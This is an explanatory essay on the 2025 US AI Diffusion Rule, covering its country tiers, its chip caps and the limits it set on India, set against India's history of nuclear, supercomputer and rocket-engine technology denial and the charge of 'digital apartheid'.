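# The US AI Diffusion Rule and the charge of "digital apartheid"

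## What the January 2025 rule did and where it put India

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a US regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips companies could ship to most countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and everyone else, including India, could buy up to a limit. Some critics in India and elsewhere in the Global South saw this as a colonial ranking of nations, a charge summed up in the phrase "digital apartheid". Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS began to withdraw the rule two days earlier, as the law firm Morrison Foerster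 noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Export controls and AI chips

An export control is a law that requires government permission, called a licence, before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, decide which destinations need a licence for each, and write exceptions. BIS also announces in advance how it is likely to decide applications. Under a "presumption of approval" an exporter can expect a licence unless something looks wrong, and under a "presumption of denial" the exporter can expect to be refused.

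These controls still apply after the goods leave the United States. A company in Singapore that wants to resell a controlled American chip to a third country may need US permission for that "re-export". Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with certain US technology, software or equipment.

AI chips fall under these laws because they are "dual-use", meaning the same processors can train a model for drug discovery or one for a military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted them in October 2022, in a rule aimed at China. In its 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS restated its concern that foreign military and intelligence services could use advanced AI to speed up planning and logistics, run autonomous weapons and watch their own citizens. BIS had extended the controls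 to more countries in October 2023, and according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, it again cited China's aim of overtaking the US military with the help of AI.

The earlier rules were based on the view that even a small number of chips was dangerous in the wrong hands, while the 2025 rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to everyone else. BIS gave two main reasons for the broader controls. The first was diversion, since Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips that they could not import directly. The second was the location of "frontier" AI, the most capable models at any given time. BIS expected such models to make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons and to mount cyberattacks, so it wanted the large clusters of chips that train them to be in places with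 a low risk of theft or misuse. Controlling chips was practical because training a leading model takes thousands of them running for months.

The rule also had a commercial aim. The administration called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails" in the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS accepted that much of the world would not get the economic and social benefits of AI unless trusted foreign companies could buy chips in large quantities. Most of the rule's text is devoted to exceptions meant to allow those purchases.

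### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, including close allies. It then relaxed that requirement depending on the country, the size of the order and the type of buyer.

BIS used a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips the requirement covered and to count them. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little over 15,800. The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to somewhat weaker chips with high performance for their area. Chips below that line, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count against any country's limit, as Rhodium Group's *Silent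 Saboteurs* (2025) points out.

BIS did not number its three groups of countries. The names Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 came from commentators.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). According to BIS, the governments of these places had taken measures against diversion, and companies there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. A company in Tier 1 could receive any number of chips without a licence once it had signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training frontier models. Any parent company also had to have its headquarters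 in Tier 1, so the London subsidiary of an Indian company could not use this exception.

Tier 3 covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept the existing rules for them, with a presumption of denial.

Tier 2 covered all the remaining countries, and Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it a catch-all. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) lists India there with Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and several NATO members, including Poland and the Baltic states. BIS set out its tests for Tier 1 but did not explain how individual countries had fared on them, so the reasons for India's place are partly guesswork. Harithas suggested that India's close and growing ties with Washington had not outweighed its legacy of non-alignment, the policy of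 staying outside the great powers' blocs.

### What a Tier 2 country could buy

Small orders were the easiest way to buy chips under the rule. Any company that was neither located in nor owned from a Tier 3 country could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips also had to ship directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below this limit and would not count against national caps.

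Larger orders needed a licence and were subject to the country cap. Each Tier 2 country, whatever its size, was allocated a total of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Applications had a presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation, after which BIS would refuse them. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the order specified. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards the allocation, and chips that broke, were lost or left the country no longer counted.

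A government could up to double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. BIS included a list in the rule for countries with such arrangements, but it was empty on the day of publication.

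To get very large numbers of chips, a company needed Validated End User (VEU) status. BIS approves a VEU in advance, so its suppliers need no separate licence for each shipment. BIS had opened the scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the new rule split the data-centre part in two.

National VEU status was open to companies with headquarters anywhere outside Tier 3. It came with a ceiling that rose by steps:

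| Date | Ceiling for one company in one country (TPP) | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| End of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The ceiling applied per company and per country. Two approved companies in India would each have had the full amount, and one company building in both India and Brazil would have needed two approvals and had an allocation in each. These allocations did not count against the country cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's online guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives the example of a "company ABC". If ABC lacks VEU status, its licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes a national VEU, they count against its own allocation instead.

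BIS set these ceilings to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Approval carried heavy conditions. A VEU had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for civilian cloud services. It had to vet its staff, keep windows out of its server rooms, and have 24-hour roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in Tier 3, which in practice meant China. Twice a year it had to account for its chips, and a national VEU also had to list its customers. The text was inconsistent on the role of governments. Under one passage, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national VEU, while the guidelines for applicants made an arrangement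 between the two governments a condition.

Universal VEU status was for companies with headquarters in Tier 1, above all the large US cloud providers. A single approval let such a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, and BIS undertook to decide complete applications within 30 days, a deadline it did not set for national status. The limits here were shares of the company's own computing power:

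- no more than 25% outside Tier 1 altogether
- no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1
- for US companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

A US company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in India and up to 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries combined. These chips would not have counted against the host country's cap.

### The control on model weights

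BIS also controlled the export of AI models for the first time. It did so through their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of "closed" models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken 10^26 computational operations or more. It applied a presumption of denial to recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could keep such weights in Tier 2 countries if the data centre met the security standards.

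The control extended to models that foreign companies had trained on US-controlled chips. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal such models. BIS placed no new limit on using advanced models over the internet, so a company in Bengaluru could keep querying an American model, but it could not expect to receive a copy of the weights to run on its own machines. A VEU of either kind also needed permission from BIS to train a model above the threshold in India.

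### India's allowance in chips

BIS set its caps in TPP, so the number of chips a cap allowed depended on the model. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a cap of 790,000,000 allowed roughly 50,000 of them. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so the same cap allowed only about 22,000. For the GB300, the generation after that, Harithas calculated that it allowed 13,192.

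The total computing power is the same in each case, because each newer chip does more work and uses up more of the allowance. But the frontier keeps advancing. Harithas used an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years to calculate that the cap would equal about 6,400 chips of the kind on sale in 2027.

Licences under the country cap were only one of India's routes to chips. Satya Shoova Sahu and Ashwin Prasad Rao of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, counted four in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...* (31 January 2025): these licences, small orders, national VEU status and an older scheme called the General VEU. The table covers the first three and universal VEU status.

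| Route | Limit applies to | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences under the country cap | India as a whole, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| The same, with a government arrangement | India as a whole, 2025–2027 | up to 100,000 | up to 44,000 |
| Small orders | each company, each year | 1,700 | 750 |
| National VEU | each company, in each country | 320,000 by 2027 | 141,000 by 2027 |
| Universal VEU | each company, in each country | 7% of the company's total | 7% of the company's total |

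A single Indian company with national VEU status could therefore have held more than six times the basic country cap by 2027. Sahu and Rao compared this allowance of 320,000 H100s with the 100,000 in Elon Musk's xAI cluster, Colossus, which they described as the largest publicly known at the time. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission was then aiming for between 10,000 and 18,000 chips in the whole country. Even so, there was disagreement over whether the limits would have held India back.

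Sahu and Rao called national VEU status the "cornerstone" of India's access, and thought it implausible that the US government would grant it to any Indian company without assurances from the Indian government. Licences under the cap were better suited to urgent projects, and they expected BIS to grant these first come, first served. Small orders were enough for scientific research or drug discovery but useless for training advanced models.

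The General VEU dated from 2007, and the 2025 text still allowed only companies in China and India to use it. BIS set no allocation of AI chips under it. Sahu and Rao doubted that it still mattered, now that India had joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

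## Earlier technology controls on India and the phrase "nuclear apartheid"

Indian diplomats accused the great powers of "apartheid" over technology almost sixty years before the AI Diffusion Rule. They objected to what Indian policy writers call "technology denial", supplier states' refusal to sell a country technology with military uses. India faced such refusals over nuclear supplies, supercomputers and rocket engines, and these disputes shaped how many Indians interpreted the rule, which capped India's access to AI chips.

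### How "apartheid" became a word about technology

Apartheid, Afrikaans for "apartness", was the system of racial rule that South Africa's white minority imposed from 1948 until the early 1990s. Officials assigned every person to a racial group, which determined where people could live and work, which schools they could attend and whether they could vote. In 1946, before the system had its name, the UN General Assembly put the treatment of people of Indian origin in South Africa on its agenda at India's request, according to South African History Online's *India Against Apartheid*.

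Indian diplomats extended the word "apartheid" to nuclear technology during the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India wanted the right to carry out "peaceful nuclear explosions", for example to dig canals. The United States offered to provide such explosions as a commercial service to countries without nuclear weapons, which would not be allowed to build the devices themselves. India called this "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, a study of Indian government papers by the Delhi defence institute IDSA. IDSA credits the phrase to the delegate M.A. Husain, in speeches of 1967 and 1968, while Firstpost credits another delegate, V.C. Trivedi. Either way, the phrase is older than Jaswant Singh's 1998 article, which Foreign Policy In Focus suggested may have been its origin.

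The same papers give some reason to be cautious about the language. In an April 1968 note, Husain called India's distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable". A committee of senior officials wanted the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then say they did not go far enough. IDSA concludes that India had already decided to stay out, largely to keep open the option of building a bomb, and that its idealism was partly a cover for this. The complaint about unequal treatment could still be correct.

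### Singh's argument and the replies to it

The NPT recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, as Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* explains. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. India could not, because it first tested a device in 1974, and it has never signed the treaty.

India tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs*. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) mainly criticises the 1995 decision by the treaty's members to extend it indefinitely, and does not mention the cut-off date. The treaty's original term was 25 years, so until 1995 the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states could be seen as temporary. Singh argued that the extension made their arsenals lawful for ever,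 with no deadline for giving them up.

Singh's second argument was that India lacked the nuclear protection that much of the world had. Nuclear weapons protected NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and Russia and China had their own. By Singh's count, only Africa and southern Asia were left out, and India also faced China, which was helping Pakistan's nuclear programme without penalty. Singh described these "differentiated standards of national security" as "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". Singh asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West, and argued that the world should either disarm or accept that every country's security counted equally.

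In practice India did neither. Under the heading "Join the Club", Singh declared it a nuclear-weapon state, but its joining did nothing for the many countries that remained outside. Writing in Himal Southasian, a critic of the tests dismissed the idea of an anti-imperialist bomb and said India had "taken the inglorious path of the nuclear states".

Defenders of the NPT describe it as a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would work towards disarmament. They also had a choice about the treaty, whereas black South Africans never had a vote on apartheid. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, including India's.

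The stronger reply is that an unequal treaty can leave even the countries without nuclear weapons safer than they would be if any country were free to build them. Each new nuclear state makes it harder to keep weapons away from terrorists and criminal groups, as the Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* argued after the 1998 tests. The political scientist Joseph Nye, a former US assistant secretary of defence, saw a strong moral case for stopping further proliferation. But Nye (2005) also held that the treaty's obligations bind the five recognised nuclear states, though they do not require prompt disarmament where that would reduce stability.

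The bargain looks weakest on that qualification, and people with no interest in an Indian bomb have said so. *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* quotes Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference and later saw little hope for non-proliferation under "the rules of nuclear apartheid". Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who had campaigned against apartheid itself, also used the phrase, but he wanted no country to have nuclear weapons (Tutu 2011). George Perkovich, a historian of India's bomb, thought politics and pride explained the 1998 tests better than security did. Even so, Perkovich (1998) warned in *Think Again* that perceived unfairness is a powerful political force, especially in former colonies, whether or not one accepts the charge of racism.

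### Nuclear supplies after 1974

India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear device in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided their supplies for peaceful use. The main nuclear supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and Indian engineers had to finish a half-built Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan, which entered service in 1981.

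Over the following decades India learned to enrich uranium, produce heavy water and build its own reactors. This was slow and expensive, and it took resources from other development goals, according to Arindam Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), a study for the Takshashila Institution. But India could not make up for its shortage of uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity, mainly for lack of fuel.

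In September 2008, after pressure from Washington, the suppliers' group gave India a waiver to trade in civil nuclear fuel and technology without joining the NPT or giving up any weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described this as all the benefits of membership with none of the drawbacks. In exchange, India agreed to put more of its civil reactors under international inspection. The rule stayed in place for other countries outside the treaty. India later applied to join the group, but China blocked it.

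### The Cray supercomputers and PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on weaker computers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (1986). It could also help design nuclear weapons, and US officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They reportedly wanted Americans to operate the machine or inspect it without warning, and India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. The two sides agreed on other safeguards in December 1986, and President Reagan approved them in a March 1987 letter held by the National Security Archive.

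India wanted the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 it accepted the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million. The Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* that only Western allies and one oil company had bought that model until then. When a member of parliament asked why India had settled for an inferior machine, the minister, K. Natwar Singh, replied that the processors were identical and only the capacity was lower, according to the Rajya Sabha's record, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987).

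Cray built a second supercomputer for India, a $10 million machine meant for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but never delivered it. US officials spent two years arguing over how to keep it out of weapons work, and India gave up in December 1992. Stuart Auerbach reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993) that the machine was on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray was using its insides to test spare parts.

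By then India had spent three years and about the same sum developing its own supercomputer, PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. A PARAM cost $350,000, and the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. An official at Cray complained that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to nuclear proliferation, concluded that the policy was right because it had forced India to build its own supercomputer.

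PARAM was a smaller commercial success than this suggests. Its makers had sold 30 machines by October 1996, only four of them abroad, and Cray was back in the Indian market, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. The institute in Bangalore had bought from IBM instead. Its American machine, installed in 1994 and upgraded in 1997, was one of the most powerful computers in India, as Milhollin's group reported in the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*

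The United States tightened its controls again after the 1998 tests and relaxed them over the next two decades. In 2018 BIS moved India into a group of countries, mostly close allies, that can receive many controlled goods without individual licences. India has since built dozens of supercomputers, and according to Goswami about half of their content is made in India. But India's AIRAWAT, which ranked 75th in the world, runs on Nvidia chips.

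### The cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and produces more thrust per kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines. India needed one to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. In January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy two engines and the know-how to build more from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos.

Washington objected that the know-how could help India build missiles. In May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies, citing the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to limit missile exports. Indian scientists answered that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles, because crews must load the super-cold fuel shortly before launch. Russia gave way in July 1993 and sold India seven finished engines without the know-how.

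ISRO first flew one of the Russian engines in 2001. India's own engine failed in flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia backed out. A larger Indian engine later helped send a lander to the Moon. Even so, in November 2024 India paid SpaceX to launch a 4,700-kilogram satellite that was too heavy for Indian rockets.

The United States took ISRO off its list of restricted organisations in 2011. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, so it now has a say in the guidelines that once kept rocket engine technology from it.

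### Did denial make India self-reliant?

According to Goswami's study, the success of denial should depend partly on how much of the supply chain the supplier controls and how well it cooperates with other suppliers. Goswami calls strong control combined with strong cooperation an "Iron Gate" and gives nuclear technology as the example. Supercomputers were a "Fragile Bloc", with strong control but weak cooperation, and India had indeed looked at a Japanese machine while it was negotiating over the Cray. A country denied technology can resist if it has good research of its own and other partners to turn to.

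In a shorter essay on the same research, the Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), Goswami says of India's space programme that "the constraint became the innovation driver". This view is popular in India, but the three cases support only part of it. Denial clearly brought some projects money and urgency, and PARAM is the best example. Goswami also points to India's cheap satellite launches, but the PSLV, the rocket that made India's name in that business, has no cryogenic engine. One of its stages uses an engine that India developed from a French design under a 1970s technology-sharing agreement. The PSLV's success therefore owes at least as much to a foreign supplier's willingness to share technology as to denial.

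Nobody can know, either, what India would have built if it had been able to buy freely. It might have put less effort into developing its own technology, or it might have started from a higher level and gone further. The study's supercomputing case begins in 1998, so it leaves out the Cray dispute and PARAM, which would have been its best evidence. Suppliers also often hope only to cause delay. Goswami accepts that nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons for decades, and by that standard the twenty-year wait for an engine was a success for Washington.

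### How the old cases compare with a tiered chip rule

The nearest precedent for the AI Diffusion Rule is the Cray licence of 1987. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on AI chip controls, opens with it. India got the same processor as America's allies but less computing power, and the rule's country cap would have had roughly the same effect with Nvidia's chips. In both cases US officials worried about a third country, first the Soviet Union and later China, and asked for safeguards in return for access. The rule also resembled the 2008 waiver, because a Tier 2 government could have raised its cap through an arrangement with Washington.

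The AI Diffusion Rule also differed greatly from the earlier controls, which responded to things India had done or was doing, such as testing a bomb and developing missiles. In 2025 BIS made no such accusation and placed India in a residual group with Switzerland and Poland. India could have bought tens of thousands of advanced chips under the rule, whereas the United States had tried to block the engine know-how altogether. BIS could also have moved India to a less restricted group by amending a list, but India can do nothing now to meet a cut-off date of 1967.

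However, India would have found it harder to get around the chip rule by building its own machines. PARAM's designers got around the Cray restrictions by connecting ordinary processors that anyone could buy. The 2025 rule applied to the processors themselves, and no Indian company could make a comparable one.

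## The case against the tiers in 2025 and the replies to it

Indian criticism of the AI Diffusion Rule began within days of its publication, and most of it was milder than the word "apartheid". On 17 January 2025, CIO Insider's *India's AI hardware plans Could be Challenged by Planned Ban on Exporting* (2025) reported a warning from the semiconductor industry group IESA about India's AI hardware plans. Later that month, a critic in the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat described "a new, two-tiered world order". Around March, a New Delhi economist wrote in The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* that the rule might widen the divide between the first and third worlds. South Africa was also in the capped group, according to TechCentral's *US moves to restrict AI chip sales to much of the world* (2025). A commentary in ITWeb Africa called the rule "emblematic of a new technology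 cold war".

None of these writers called the rule "digital apartheid". A Worldcrunch analysis written from Paris used the phrase, but to describe the short list of countries that have AI data centres. Anyone applying it to the rule has to build the case from smaller charges: that the tiers ranked nations by loyalty to Washington, that they followed the old colonial map, that the caps would have held India back, and that the ranking would last.

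### Loyalty or diversion

According to the critic in The Diplomat, the 18 allies in Tier 1 had all sided openly with Washington on China, especially on export controls, and Israel and Singapore could probably have joined them by doing the same. On this view, a country's tier depended on whether it sided with Washington on China rather than on how it had used its chips.

Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at NASSCOM, India's software industry association, made a similar complaint in early 2025. Shekhar accepted controls on China, and on countries that help China evade them, if Washington identified those countries from evidence and not speculation. But the rule restricted about 150 countries with nearly three quarters of the world's population, which Shekhar attributed to "an excess of fear". India was also the only member of the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Japan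 and Australia, outside Tier 1.

The reply is that BIS was looking for places where chips might be diverted to China or Russia. Its lists fit this explanation better than loyalty alone. Poland and the Baltic states strongly supported US security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet all were in Tier 2. Harithas inferred that BIS also applied an unofficial test of whether a country's own re-export controls and enforcement matched those of the United States.

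India was vulnerable on this point. Ajay Shah's January 2025 column for the Business Standard, *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, cited reports that an Indian company had imported 1,100 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and sold them on to Russia for $300 million. At Shah's price of about $25,000 a chip, 1,100 chips would cost less than $30 million, so the goods were presumably whole servers. The worry in Malaysia was partly about Chinese companies renting data centres. Harithas expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of capacity there by 2027.

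This reply only partly answers the charge, because one of BIS's two tests, shared security interests, was itself a test of alignment. Outsiders cannot tell whether India fell short on that test or on enforcement. The economist in The Secretariat guessed that Washington still saw India as "a defiant state", and noted that vague criteria would be useful in negotiations. BIS's case would have been much stronger if it had given reasons for each country.

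### The colonial map

Fifteen of the 18 allies were Western, and the other three were Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The list included Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, but no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia or Southeast Asia. This understandably reminded people in former colonies of colonial rule.

The rest of the map fits the charge badly. Portugal, which held Goa until 1961 and its African colonies until the 1970s, was in Tier 2. Tier 1 included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Switzerland and Israel. Ireland, South Korea and Taiwan, which had all lived under foreign rule, were in Tier 1. Some developing countries stood to gain from the rule. Companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and Harithas pointed out that the rule would have let them make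 small purchases without one.

Scholars who write about AI and colonialism usually address more than how countries are divided on a map. In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) draw on Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of legal thought which holds that international law keeps global hierarchies in place. They argue that powerful states write the rules for AI and African states have to adopt them, much as colonies received foreign legal codes. They also compare foreign companies' harvesting of African data to the colonial trade in raw materials.

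The point about who writes the rules applies well to the AI Diffusion Rule, since BIS decided the tiers alone. The point about extraction applies less well, because colonial powers took goods out of poorer countries, whereas BIS was limiting what went in. China's position also fits the colonial reading poorly. Kritik Bakış's *AI Is Recreating a Colonial World Order* (2026) puts China at the top of the AI economy's hierarchy, alongside Silicon Valley and Europe, but BIS ranked it at the bottom.

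### The gap that existed anyway

Much of the inequality that critics saw in the rule predated it. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins looked at where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out Nvidia's AI chips in October 2023, fifteen months before BIS issued the rule. They counted "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres. Only 30 countries had a region with these chips, and 49 of the 101 such regions were in the United States and China.

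The researchers then sorted countries by the quality of the chips on offer. Besides the two leaders, 15 places had chips well suited to training models. The researchers called this group the "Compute North", and India was its only member from the Global South. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only an older chip better suited to running finished models. They called everywhere else a "Compute Desert".

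BIS's tiers resembled this division. BIS later put 11 of the 15 places in the Compute North in Tier 1, and all of the Compute South except Taiwan in Tier 2. India, like Israel and Singapore, had training chips in its cloud regions but was still put in Tier 2, the capped group, so Indians had more reason than most to feel demoted.

Export controls explained why no cloud company offered the H100 in China, but not why most other countries had older chips too. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed suggested commercial reasons. New chips probably reached American data centres first. The first big cluster of AI developers was also in the United States, and developers elsewhere could send their training jobs there with little loss of performance. Cloud companies therefore had little reason to build the same capacity in many places. The census counted locations, not chips, and left out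 companies' private clusters. The interviewees thought a count of chips would have made the American lead look larger.

The Oxford group later extended the census to nine cloud companies. Satariano and Mozur's *The Global A.I. Divide*, in the New York Times, reported that 32 countries, or about 16% of all nations, had large AI data centres. The Oxford paper counts 33, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, and only 24 of those had hardware for training. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reported that American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

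Worldcrunch said this list "sketches out a digital apartheid that will be very difficult to overcome". The rule cannot have caused the gap, because BIS never enforced it. If BIS had enforced it, the rule could have made the gap harder to close, provided the caps stopped anyone from buying chips they wanted.

### Would the caps have held India back?

The basic country cap would almost certainly not have constrained the Indian government's own programme. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* reported that the government was sourcing about 10,000 AI chips for its IndiaAI Mission in January 2025. That was a fifth of the cap, which the article wrongly treated as annual. An Indian official told the Economic Times that the rule was "not an immediate crisis", though worth raising with Washington.

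Shah went further and argued that the rule made no important difference to India's growth. India's great success is in exporting services, which earned $341 billion in 2023–24. An American bank could keep its AI systems in the United States while its staff in India, or an Indian contractor such as Infosys, worked on them remotely. Indian firms serving the home market could rent computing power abroad, order small quantities of chips without a licence, or buy weaker chips that were good enough to run finished models. Shah thought talk of India as an AI leader was exaggerated and wanted policy to focus on prosperity "and not on pride".

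Shah also assumed that India's data-centre companies would have to share a ceiling of 100,000 chips, but it applied to each approved company separately, so the limit was looser than the column suggested.

The limits were low compared with what Indian companies hoped to build. Harithas thought India would be the hardest-hit country after Malaysia, with about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned. Mukesh Ambani's Reliance Industries had announced its own three-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, at a cost of $20–30 billion. An H100 uses somewhat more than a kilowatt once its server and cooling are included, so even the 2027 ceiling of 320,000 chips would have needed only about half a gigawatt. Reliance could not have filled Jamnagar with its own AI chips. It could have leased space to American cloud companies, but each could have put no more than 7% of its computing power in India.

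People in the industry raised the same problem at an April 2025 meeting between Indian and US officials, companies and researchers. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, report that an executive from an American chip firm expected India to exceed the cap soon, because it allowed only about 17,000 next-generation chips. The 7% limit could also affect American cloud companies that already had a lot of capacity in India. Chaudhuri and Mohanty still called the rule's rationale "sound".

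Another worry was that people and money would leave countries outside Tier 1. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* accepted that India could have had all the chips it wanted for the next few years. But many multinationals run engineering offices in India, which might have needed authorisation for chips, or gone without once the country cap was full. Companies might then have moved their most advanced work to Tier 1 countries, and skilled Indians might have followed. This is plausible, but the rule was withdrawn before anyone could measure it.

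The economist in The Secretariat was mistaken in warning that Indian start-ups could lose access to Meta's Llama and OpenAI's models. The rule exempted published weights such as Llama's and put no new limit on using models over the internet.

Commentators also disagreed about how many chips a country needs to compete. The critic in The Diplomat thought the caps were already pointless, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model on little more than 2,000 chips. Sahu and Rao cited reports that DeepSeek's next model, R1, had taken the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. If the higher figure is right, that model alone would have used up a Tier 2 country's whole basic allocation.

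### Would the ranking have lasted?

Harithas called the one-generation lag that BIS built into its ceilings "a public, institutionalized reminder" that Tier 2 countries could not be first-tier players no matter how much they invested. The Takshashila Institution argued that the controls treated these countries as followers rather than partners.

However, the tiers and caps could change. Governments and companies could earn better terms, and BIS planned to review the limits each year after 2027. US policy had also given India special treatment before. Pradhan (2025), of the Indian defence institute IDSA, noted that the older General VEU scheme allowed India some military uses of controlled goods, while China could use them only for civilian purposes.

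But Washington set the terms. Sahu and Rao observed that the rule "generously rewards alignment with U.S. strategic interests". Smaller Indian data-centre operators would have struggled to pay for the security required for VEU status. A company that had dropped its Chinese suppliers to qualify, and built its data centres around American chips, would have found it expensive to switch later to a supplier such as China's Huawei. India could have bought more chips, but only by depending more on the United States.

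Many of the rule's critics did not object to this kind of ranking itself. The April meeting recommended basing the caps on a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. On 8 May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the Trump administration to keep some version of the tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland better. Promoting India to Tier 1 would have done nothing for the countries left outside it, just as India's entry into the nuclear club in 1998 did nothing for the countries outside that club.

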